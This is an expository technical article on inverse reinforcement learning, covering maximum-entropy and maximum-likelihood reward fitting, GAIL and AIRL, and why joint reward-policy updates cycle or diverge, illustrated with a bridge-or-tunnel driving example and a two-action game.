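# Learning a reward function and a policy together from a few expert demonstrations

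## The problem: inferring a goal from a few examples

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from recordings of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead takes a set of expert demonstrations and produces a reward function that would account for them. Most methods train a policy, a rule for acting, at the same time, because the usual way to test a guessed reward is to see how a learner pursuing it would behave.

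Researchers infer goals from examples because many goals are harder to state than to act on. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and the nuisance of changing lanes too often, and a reward function has to assign a weight to each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights. They reported that, in practice, engineers tweaked the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

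### Three drives to the station

Suppose a car has to learn the way from a house to a station from only three recorded drives by the same person. A river road leads from the house to a junction, where the driver can take a bridge or a tunnel. Each leads to the station with no further choices. The driver took the bridge on two days and the tunnel on one.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the standard model for such problems, the Markov decision process. A state describes everything about the present situation that is relevant to what happens next, here the stretch of road the car is on. An action is a choice the driver can make, such as turning onto the bridge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The outcome of a turn is practically certain on a dry, empty road but not on ice. A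 policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and a demonstration, or expert trajectory, is one recorded run of states and actions.

The reward function $r(s,a)$ puts a number on each step. For this driver it might be minus the minutes spent. The return of a drive is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

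$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a drive over stretches of two, one and three minutes has a return of $-(2 + 0.9 + 2.43) = -5.33$. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Much of this field relies on a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted in the same way. The choice at the junction comes at the second step, so each visit there counts 0.9. Across the three recordings, the pair "junction, bridge" therefore has an occupancy of two thirds of 0.9, or 0.6, and "junction, tunnel" has 0.3. Expected return is occupancy times reward, summed over all pairs. A learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's therefore earns the same expected return as the expert under every reward function, including the expert's own, which nobody has written down. The imitation gap, meaning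 the difference in expected return between expert and learner, is then zero.

### Copying the driver

Behaviour cloning is the direct approach and uses no rewards. It treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem and fits a policy that makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Trained on the three drives, the policy would take the bridge about two times in three. It would learn nothing about the side streets, because the driver never went there.

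That gap matters because a cloned policy does not stay on the expert's roads. A small error takes it somewhere the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger errors that take it further away. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as compounding error. Suppose a cloned driver has a 1% chance of taking a wrong turn at each junction and, once off the recorded roads, never finds the way back. On a trip of 20 junctions, it can expect to be lost at about two of them. On a trip of 40, it can expect to be lost at about seven, nearly four times as many. A driver who recovered straight after each mistake would expect to be lost at 0.2 junctions on the shorter trip and 0.4 on the longer one.

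*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that researchers have known of the problem since the earliest cloned policies in 1988. When actions are discrete, the error grows at most with the square of the task's length, as in the example. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint torques, the error can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in systems that look benign. The same paper adds that plain cloning avoids this exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough.

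Cloning can still work well despite these problems. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites tasks on which policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded and the competing reinforcement-learning methods failed. It recommends checking for causes of failure such as poor coverage of states in the demonstrations before blaming supervised learning itself.

IRL addresses compounding error by letting the learner practise. A learner with a reward function can drive by itself, get lost, and find out which way back scores better. *Pitfalls* shows that when the system being controlled may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential error, so inferring a reward without trial runs would not help. Practice requires environment interactions, the learner's own runs on the road or in a simulator, which researchers count separately from expert demonstrations.

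### What a reward is good for

A reward function can also apply to situations the expert never encountered. If the driver's reward depends on minutes, tolls and turns, it applies to every street in the city. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares in which the reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks a square belonged to. A policy for that grid needs an entry for each of the 16,384 squares, while the reward needs only 64 numbers. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A simpler method, which copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one and otherwise moved at random, needed far more demonstrations. The comparison somewhat favors IRL, because Abbeel and Ng's method also had the list of blocks and an exact model of how moves work on the grid, and the copying method used neither.

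A reward also remains useful when circumstances change. If the city closes the bridge, a cloned policy that has learned to take the bridge two times in three is useless, but a reward still ranks the remaining roads. Economists infer preferences for the same reason, in a separately developed field called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers estimated what Danish car buyers want from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Past variation in the tax was too small to show directly what a cut would do, but the researchers could use the estimated preferences to compute how the same people would behave under other tax rates.

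A person can also read a reward, at least a simple one. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated several styles, including a "nice" one that avoids collisions and a "nasty" one that seeks them out. Their method gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. These weights show which style avoids collisions, which is hard to see in a policy's table of action probabilities. Abbeel and Ng cautioned, however, that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes inspection its main argument, proposing a reward model that people can audit and edit and that would outlast any particular policy. It objects to traditional IRL because that approach ties learning the reward to training a policy.

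Demonstrations are scarcer for some tasks than for others. Gleave and Toyer note that carmakers can collect them cheaply from their customers' ordinary driving. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that a reward learned from real trips improved route quality by 16–24%, and Rawat and Rust put the number of trips at 110 million. For a robot arm, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a laboratory can easily vary the mass or friction of the objects but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration, which is why one would want to learn from three demonstrations, or even one.

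### Many rewards fit the same drives

Stuart Russell posed the problem of IRL in 1998. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount, he had already observed that perfect knowledge of the expert's optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every route optimal, including the one the driver took. Russell and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, calls this difficulty "degeneracy" and suggests a heuristic for choosing among the rewards that make the expert optimal, which is to prefer one that makes the alternatives look as bad as possible.

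The zero reward is easy to rule out by assumption, but plausible alternatives are harder to exclude. The driver may prefer the bridge because it is quicker, because the tunnel charges a toll, or out of a dislike of tunnels. All three rewards can produce the same drives, but if the city abolishes the toll, only the driver who was avoiding it changes route. Gleave and Toyer distinguish differences between rewards that never change which policy is optimal, such as doubling every number, from those that do. The first kind can be ignored. The second kind may change the optimal policy only in states that no demonstration reached.

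In 2004, Abbeel and Ng dropped the requirement to recover the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as lane and collisions, and aimed for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. Such a policy gets the same total discounted reward as the expert for any choice of weights, by the same reasoning as for occupancy measures. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. They judged qualitatively that it learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute drive. They said in the abstract that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward.

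Matching the expert's feature totals also leaves the policy ambiguous. If two routes earn the same reward, the reward gives no reason to prefer one mixture of them to another, and many mixtures can match the expert's totals equally well. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Of all the distributions over routes that match the demonstrations, it selects the one with the highest entropy, since that one adds no preference that the data don't support. In later work, the learner usually maximises reward plus entropy. The resulting soft-optimal policy is unique for any given reward. It favours better actions without ruling out worse ones, which also allows for an expert who sometimes errs.

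At the junction the soft-optimal policy has a simple form. Write $R_b$ and $R_t$ for the returns from there to the station by bridge and by tunnel. Then

$$\pi(\text{bridge}) = \frac{e^{R_b}}{e^{R_b} + e^{R_t}}.$$

Equal returns give even odds, and odds of two to one mean that the bridge is better by $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The zero reward no longer fits every pattern of driving, because it now predicts that the driver is equally likely to take either route. Three drives are only weak evidence against it. Two bridges and one tunnel have probability 0.375 under even odds and 0.444 under odds of two to one. More drives would help distinguish these two cases, but drives over the same roads would never show whether the 0.69 comes from minutes, tolls or a dislike of tunnels. With entropy included, each reward has a unique optimal policy, but many rewards still lead to the same policy. Cao and colleagues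 later worked out exactly which ones do.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The learned rewards predicted new trips, with modest gains over other methods. On trips held back from training, the route their model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

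### Showing instead of specifying

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. IRL is part of that effort because rewards are hard to write down for many tasks besides driving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that specifying a reward may become extremely hard as AI systems take on more complex tasks. People who could not write down what they value in a careful driver or a considerate assistant can often demonstrate it.

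The ambiguity then becomes a safety problem. A system that infers the driver was avoiding the toll, when the driver actually disliked the tunnel, will behave correctly until the toll is removed. Amin, Jiang and Singh formalized this problem in 2017. In their setting, an agent acts for a human in a series of tasks. It receives a new demonstration each time it does worse than the human would have, and it tries to keep the number of these failures low.

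The first problem is making it possible to learn the reward and the policy together. The reward changes with the difference between the expert's driving and the policy's, and the policy changes with the reward, so each update shifts the target for the other. What makes this process unstable? Which update schedules stabilise it, and under what assumptions? How many demonstrations does the learner need to drive as well as the expert?

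## How a reward is fitted to demonstrations, and why this needs a policy

Two methods are commonly used to fit a reward to demonstrations. The first finds the most random policy that still matches the expert's average feature values, then derives the reward from the solution. The second finds the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. The two methods give the same answer when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both require the learner to work out how a policy would behave under each reward it considers.

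### Matching the expert's averages

Let $\phi(s,a)$ list the features of a state-action pair, such as minutes, tolls and turns. Write $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for an average over the learner's runs and $\mathbb{E}_E$ for an average over the expert's. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, state the maximum-entropy problem as

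$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The constraint is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and maximising $H$ breaks the ties that it leaves.

$H$ is the causal entropy, which measures the randomness of the learner's choices but not the randomness of what happens next. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* for problems in which information arrives step by step. The distinction matters when outcomes are uncertain. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a sure detour and a shortcut that fails half the time, with a reward of 1 for arriving and −100 for failing. If the transition probabilities are simply inserted into the 2008 model of whole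 routes, it treats good luck as something the agent can choose for a penalty of $\ln 2$. It can then predict the shortcut, although the detour is better on average.

The standard way to solve a constrained problem like this is to put a price on each violation. With prices $\theta$, one per feature, the objective becomes the Lagrangian

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \theta \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

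When the weights $\theta$ are fixed, the expert's term in the objective is constant, so the best policy maximises its entropy plus its discounted total of $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. Therefore $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$ is a reward function, even though the original problem did not contain one.

The policy that maximises $\Lambda$ is the soft-optimal policy for this reward. If the transition probabilities are known, soft value iteration computes it by working backwards from the end of the task:

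$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, and $V(s)$ is a smoothed maximum of $Q(s,a)$ over actions. At the junction on the river road, the two $Q$ values are the returns $R_b$ and $R_t$, so the last formula reduces to the bridge-or-tunnel odds given earlier.

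### Making the demonstrations likely

The maximum-likelihood problem begins with a reward $r_\theta$, which may be a weighted sum of features or a neural network with parameters $\theta$. Each setting of $\theta$ has one soft-optimal policy $\pi_\theta$, and the aim is to choose the $\theta$ whose policy gives the expert's actions the highest probability:

$$\max_\theta \; \ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

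Zeng and colleagues call this a bi-level problem, because evaluating any candidate reward means solving a second problem, the search for its policy.

A short calculation connects it to the maximum-entropy problem. Since $\log \pi_\theta = Q - V$, and $Q$ is the reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state, each step of a demonstration contributes $r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. When the steps are added up with their discounts, every $V$ except the one at the start cancels, which leaves

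$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - V_\theta(s_0).$$

$V_\theta(s_0)$ is the most reward plus entropy that any policy can collect from the start state $s_0$. For a linear reward, the maximum of $\Lambda$ over policies is $V_\theta(s_0)$ minus the expert's return, which equals $-\ell(\theta)$. Minimising this maximum over $\theta$ is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood.

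Zeng and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, the maximum-likelihood problem is the Lagrangian dual of the maximum-entropy problem and strong duality holds, so the two optimal values agree. By the paper's definitions, the highest log-likelihood equals *minus* the highest entropy, although the printed theorem omits the minus sign. Duality also implies that $\ell$ is concave for linear rewards, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global optimum. With neural-network rewards, neither this guarantee nor the feature-matching justification holds, though Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well.

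The cancellation of the $V$ terms assumes that the recorded transitions occur as often as the true probabilities imply, but Gleave and Toyer point out that this need not hold for a finite set of demonstrations. The cancellation is exact on a road network where each turn leads to a known street, but only approximate with a few demonstrations of a robot pushing objects that slip unpredictably.

### Correcting the reward

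To improve $\theta$, one needs the gradient of $\ell$. The expert's return contributes the expected sum of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along the demonstrations. The derivative of $V$, a log of summed exponentials, is the average of $\nabla_\theta Q$ weighted by the soft-optimal action probabilities. Each $\nabla_\theta Q$ is in turn $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ plus the discounted derivative of the next $V$. Following this to the end of the task adds up $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along the runs that the soft-optimal policy would produce, so that

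$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With a linear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is $\phi$, and the gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the policy's. If the current reward produces a policy that pays more tolls than the expert did, the weight on tolls goes down. At the optimum the totals are equal, which is the same constraint as in the maximum-entropy problem.

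The subtracted term depends on the policy. Demonstrations supply only the expert's total, and a learner that used it alone would keep raising the reward of whatever the expert did indefinitely. Whether a weight is already high enough depends on how a policy trained on the current reward behaves. The learner therefore needs that policy, or at least an estimate of its behaviour, before it can correct the reward.

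### Two actions, one number

The smallest example has one state and two actions, A and B, and ends after a single choice. The expert picks A 80% of the time. Only the reward gap $\theta = r(A) - r(B)$ matters, and the soft-optimal probability of A is the sigmoid function

$$\pi_\theta(A) = \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}.$$

The log-likelihood is $0.8 \log \sigma(\theta) + 0.2 \log(1 - \sigma(\theta))$. Its gradient is $0.8 - \sigma(\theta)$, the expert's rate of choosing A minus the policy's. The gradient is zero when $\theta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. At that point the log-likelihood is −0.50 and the policy's entropy is 0.50, as the duality requires.

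Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0, where the policy picks A half the time and the gradient is 0.3. A step size of 4 moves $\theta$ to 1.2. The policy now picks A 77% of the time, so the next step is much smaller and moves $\theta$ to 1.33. The step after that moves it to 1.37. This is quick because the sigmoid gives the soft-optimal policy immediately after every change of $\theta$. In most tasks, the learner has to find that policy by training.

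With very few demonstrations, $\theta$ in this example can grow without limit. An expert who picks A 80% of the time has a 51% chance of picking it in three out of three demonstrations. The gradient is then $1 - \sigma(\theta)$, which never reaches zero, so each update increases $\theta$. Practical methods therefore restrain the reward. Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule that acts like a penalty on large weights. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) caps the sum of the weights' absolute values.

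### The nested loop and its price

The classical algorithm follows the gradient literally:

1. Choose initial reward parameters $\theta$.
2. Train a policy on $r_\theta$ until it is soft-optimal.
3. Run that policy, or compute its occupancy measure, to obtain its expected sum of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$.
4. Subtract this from the same sum over the demonstrations, and move $\theta$ a small step in the direction of the difference.
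5. Return to step 2, and stop when the difference is close to zero.

The policy search runs as an inner loop within the outer loop of reward updates. Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this procedure is dual ascent. Each round solves the policy problem completely for a fixed reward, then adjusts the reward. Because the policy is always optimal for the current reward, every reward update uses the true gradient, apart from sampling error.

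This was practical for Ziebart and colleagues' work on Pittsburgh's taxis because the road map supplied every transition. Even so, they saved time by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes. A robot arm has no such map, so step 2 becomes a full reinforcement-learning problem that the learner solves by trial and error. If one such problem takes a million environment interactions and the reward needs 300 updates, learning from the same set of demonstrations takes 300 million interactions, less whatever the learner saves by starting each search from the previous policy.

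Renard and colleagues describe the same procedure as a zero-sum game. A policy player maximises reward plus entropy, while a reward player tries to make the expert look as close to optimal as possible:

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The solution is a saddle point, a reward and policy pair in which neither player can do better by changing alone. In the two-action example, it is a reward gap of $\ln 4$ and a policy that picks A 80% of the time. The nested loop approaches the saddle point by fully optimizing the policy before each reward update.

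### Updating the reward during the policy search

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, turned the two loops inside out. Their method updates the reward in the middle of a single policy search. In each round the learner runs its current policy, adds the new runs to a store of all earlier ones, refits the reward using that store, and then improves the policy a little. (They learn a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.)

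The gradient still depends on the behaviour of the soft-optimal policy, which the learner no longer has. Finn and colleagues estimate that behaviour by importance sampling, which reweights runs from one policy so that their average resembles that of another. In the two-action example, suppose the reward gap is 1 but the learner still picks A in five runs out of ten. Each run is weighted by $e^{\text{reward}}$ divided by the learner's probability of making that choice. With $r(B)$ set to zero, each A run weighs $e/0.5 = 5.44$ and each B run $1/0.5 = 2$. The weighted share of A is $5.44/7.44$, or 73%. This is exactly $\sigma(1)$, the soft-optimal policy's probability of picking A, so the learner gets the correct gradient even though its own policy picks A only half the time.

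This works only if the learner's runs include the behaviour in question. A learner that picks A once in a hundred runs will probably not pick it at all in fifty, and reweighting cannot make up for a choice that never appears in the runs. The policy therefore has to keep improving alongside the reward. Finn and colleagues also found that, with small batches, they had to add the demonstrations to the learner's runs. Otherwise the objective frequently became unbounded, presumably because the fit could keep raising the reward of demonstrated behaviour that none of the sampled runs contained.

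*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) then showed that sample-based maximum-entropy IRL is mathematically equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN has a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell those samples from real data. In the IRL version, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real data. The discriminator also receives the probability that the policy assigned to each sample.

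### GAIL: a classifier supplies the reward

Ho and Ermon arrived at GANs through occupancy measures. They proved that if the reward can be any function, IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. A learner could therefore match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without learning a reward. But with few demonstrations, an exact match is undesirable. Almost every state-action pair in a large environment has an occupancy of zero in the recordings, so the learner would have to avoid every street the driver happened not to use. Ho and Ermon instead minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a smoother measure of how far apart two distributions are, which a discriminator can estimate from samples.

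Ho and Ermon's algorithm is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In each round, the learner runs its policy and collects state-action pairs. A discriminator, which estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a pair came from the expert, takes one gradient step towards separating these pairs from the expert's. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ as the probability that the pair came from the learner.) The policy then takes one step of reinforcement learning with $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as its reward, so pairs that look more like the expert's get a higher reward. This step uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change at once.

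Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. On one task, Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needed many environment interactions, about as many as TRPO had used to train the expert from the true reward. That is still far fewer than the nested loop needs when it starts every search from scratch, because it then uses roughly that many for each reward update.

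### What the discriminator's reward measures

In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) write that GAIL and its variants remain the standard approach to imitation, but argue that these methods gave up an important feature of the dual problem, its global reward. A policy trained from scratch on a global reward can learn the expert's behaviour, whereas the discriminator's reward is a local correction to the policy that produced the latest runs.

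The two-action example shows this difference. For a given policy, the best discriminator outputs the expert's occupancy divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's. If the learner picks A half the time, the discriminator outputs $0.8/1.3 = 0.62$ for A and $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$ for B. The table gives the resulting reward gap between A and B at three stages of training, next to the gap in the dual problem's solution.

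| Learner's probability of A | $D(A)$ | $D(B)$ | GAIL's reward gap | Gap in the dual solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.29 | +0.62 | +1.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +1.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.80 | −1.00 | +1.39 |

GAIL's reward is higher for A when the learner picks A less often than the expert does, and higher for B when the learner picks A more often. It behaves much more like the gradient $0.8 - \sigma(\theta)$ in the nested loop than like $\theta$ itself. In GAIL, information about the expert's preference for A accumulates in the policy, so a new policy trained from scratch on the final discriminator's reward would learn no preference between A and B.

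Diwan and colleagues note that GAIL has the same saddle point as the original problem but does not optimise the dual problem's reward while approaching it. They attribute the instability of adversarial methods to the local rewards used during training and to policies that are never optimal for those rewards.

### AIRL: a discriminator with a reward inside it

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover a usable reward without returning to the nested loop. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

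$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Training the discriminator $D$ changes only $f$. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Summed over a run, this gives the total of $f$ plus an entropy bonus, so $f$ takes the place of the reward in the maximum-entropy problem. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but here that implies $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. In the two-action example, $f(A) - f(B) = \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2 = \ln 4$, the same gap as in the dual solution.

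With only one state, the best discriminator gives this $f$ whatever the learner's policy is. In a larger task, the best $f$ for a given policy is $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ plus the log of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency for state $s$ to the learner's. This second term changes whenever the policy changes, so AIRL's reward is also local until the expert and learner visit every state equally often and the term disappears.

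Even at the end of training, $f = \log \pi_E$ is little more than a copy of the expert's policy. At the junction, it would show that the driver prefers the bridge but would contain nothing about minutes or tolls. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into $f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. The $h$ terms can account for the value of being well placed for later, which leaves $g$ to represent the reward of the state itself. They proved that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently linked to one another.

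In one test, AIRL learned a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged "ant". Two of the ant's legs were then shrunk and disabled, and a new policy was trained on the learned reward. This policy scored 130 in the altered body, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned before the change. On tasks where nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well.

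Fu and colleagues show that the gradient of AIRL's discriminator matches the importance-sampled maximum-likelihood gradient when the policy is already optimal for the current $f$. The nested loop meets this condition by running a full policy search in every round. GAIL and AIRL take only a few policy steps between reward updates, so each update uses a policy that is not yet optimal for the current reward, and the reward and policy can circle the saddle point instead of converging to it.

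## Why joint updates can cycle, drift or collapse

Four things commonly go wrong when a learner updates the reward and the policy together. The pair can cycle, with later updates undoing earlier ones. The policy can lag behind the reward, so the learner measures the reward's gradient on the wrong behaviour. In adversarial methods, the discriminator can separate expert from learner so easily that it provides no signal for improving the policy. Training can also settle on a reward so flat that it gives the policy almost no guidance. For GANs, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists divergence, cycling and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of sample in the data. A learner that always takes the bridge, although the expert sometimes takes the tunnel, has a form of mode collapse.

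### A cycle of five rounds

In the earlier two-action example, the expert picks A 80% of the time and $\theta$ is the reward gap between A and B. If we leave out entropy, the policy always picks the action with the higher reward. Each update still changes $\theta$ by the expert's rate of choosing A minus the policy's, with a step size of 1.

| Round | $\theta$ | Policy picks | Change in $\theta$ |
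|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | A | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | A | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | A | −0.2 |
| 5 | −0.1 | B | +0.8 |

After round 5 the gap is back at 0.7, and the same five rounds repeat forever. The cycle occurs because the optimal policy jumps from "always A" to "always B" when $\theta$ crosses zero, and no reward gap makes an 80% mixture the only optimal policy. Lag is not the cause, since the policy is optimal for the current reward in every round. A smaller reward step narrows the swings in $\theta$, but the policy still flips between the two extremes.

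The policy never settles, but it picks A in four rounds out of five, which is the expert's rate. A learner that stored all five policies and drew one at random for each run would match the expert. In a longer task, it would have to keep the same policy for the whole run so that the policies' occupancy measures are averaged. Redrawing at every step would average the action probabilities in each state, which generally gives a different occupancy measure. If the policies are neural networks, averaging their weights doesn't guarantee a match either.

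Averaging helps the reward much less than it helps the policy. The five values of $\theta$ average 0.3, and a policy trained on a reward gap of 0.3 always picks A. At the saddle point of this game, the gap is zero, so every mixture of A and B is optimal. Averaging over rounds can therefore produce a policy that imitates the expert well, but it does not produce a reward that would train another such policy.

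### Taking turns and moving together

In this two-player game, policy updates raise $\theta(p - 0.8)$ and reward updates lower it, where $p$ is the policy's probability of picking A. Suppose the policy now takes small gradient steps instead of jumping to the better action, and that $p$ is not restricted to values between 0 and 1. With $u = p - 0.8$, the objective is $\theta u$. This is the simplest bilinear game, meaning one whose objective is linear in each player's variable when the other is fixed.

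*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyzes gradient steps of size $\eta$ in this game. With simultaneous updates, each player reacts to the other's old value, and the pair spirals away from the saddle point, with $\theta^2 + u^2$ growing by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ every round. At $\eta = 0.5$, ten rounds triple the distance from the saddle point. With alternating updates, the second player reacts to the first player's new value, and the pair cycles around the saddle point at a bounded distance without reaching it. The average over alternating rounds does converge to the saddle point, with an error proportional to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, while the average over simultaneous rounds diverges.

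The geometry explains the difference. If both players moved continuously, they would circle the saddle point at a fixed distance. A simultaneous step follows the tangent to that circle and so ends slightly outside it. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved that alternating steps preserve a slightly distorted version of the squared distance. If the policy moves first in the game above, the preserved quantity is

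$$\frac{u^2 + \theta^2}{\eta} + \theta u,$$

so the pair travels around an ellipse. The steps cannot be arbitrarily large, however. In this game the geometric mean of the two step sizes has to stay below 2, and *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the corresponding limit for equal steps. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, print their boundedness result without any limit, but with both step sizes at 3 the distance eventually grows nearly sevenfold per round.

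The *Negative Momentum* paper also shows that the two step sizes affect the eigenvalues that govern long-run behaviour only through their product. Doubling the policy's step size and halving the reward's leaves these eigenvalues unchanged, so making one player faster cannot by itself stabilise a purely bilinear game. One way to pull the players towards the equilibrium is negative momentum, which subtracts a fraction of a player's previous move from its next one. This makes the pair converge when the players update in turn. Another is extrapolation, in which each player computes its gradient at a predicted future point.

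Limits on the players' choices change these results somewhat. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which both players choose probabilities for their options. If the equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, the average over $T$ rounds of alternating play has an error of order $1/T$, compared with the known $1/\sqrt{T}$ for simultaneous play. Cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many. Alternation does not speed up every algorithm, though. The paper cites a proof that alternating fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour, can do no better than $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case.

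### What entropy adds

With entropy restored, the soft-optimal policy changes smoothly with the reward, and the saddle point has a gap of $\ln 4$. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* uses a similar term, a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution, and argues that it stabilises the game by making the saddle point unique. Uniqueness alone does not ensure stability, because $\theta u$ is unstable and also has a unique saddle point. Such a term helps more by pulling the updates inward, toward the saddle point.

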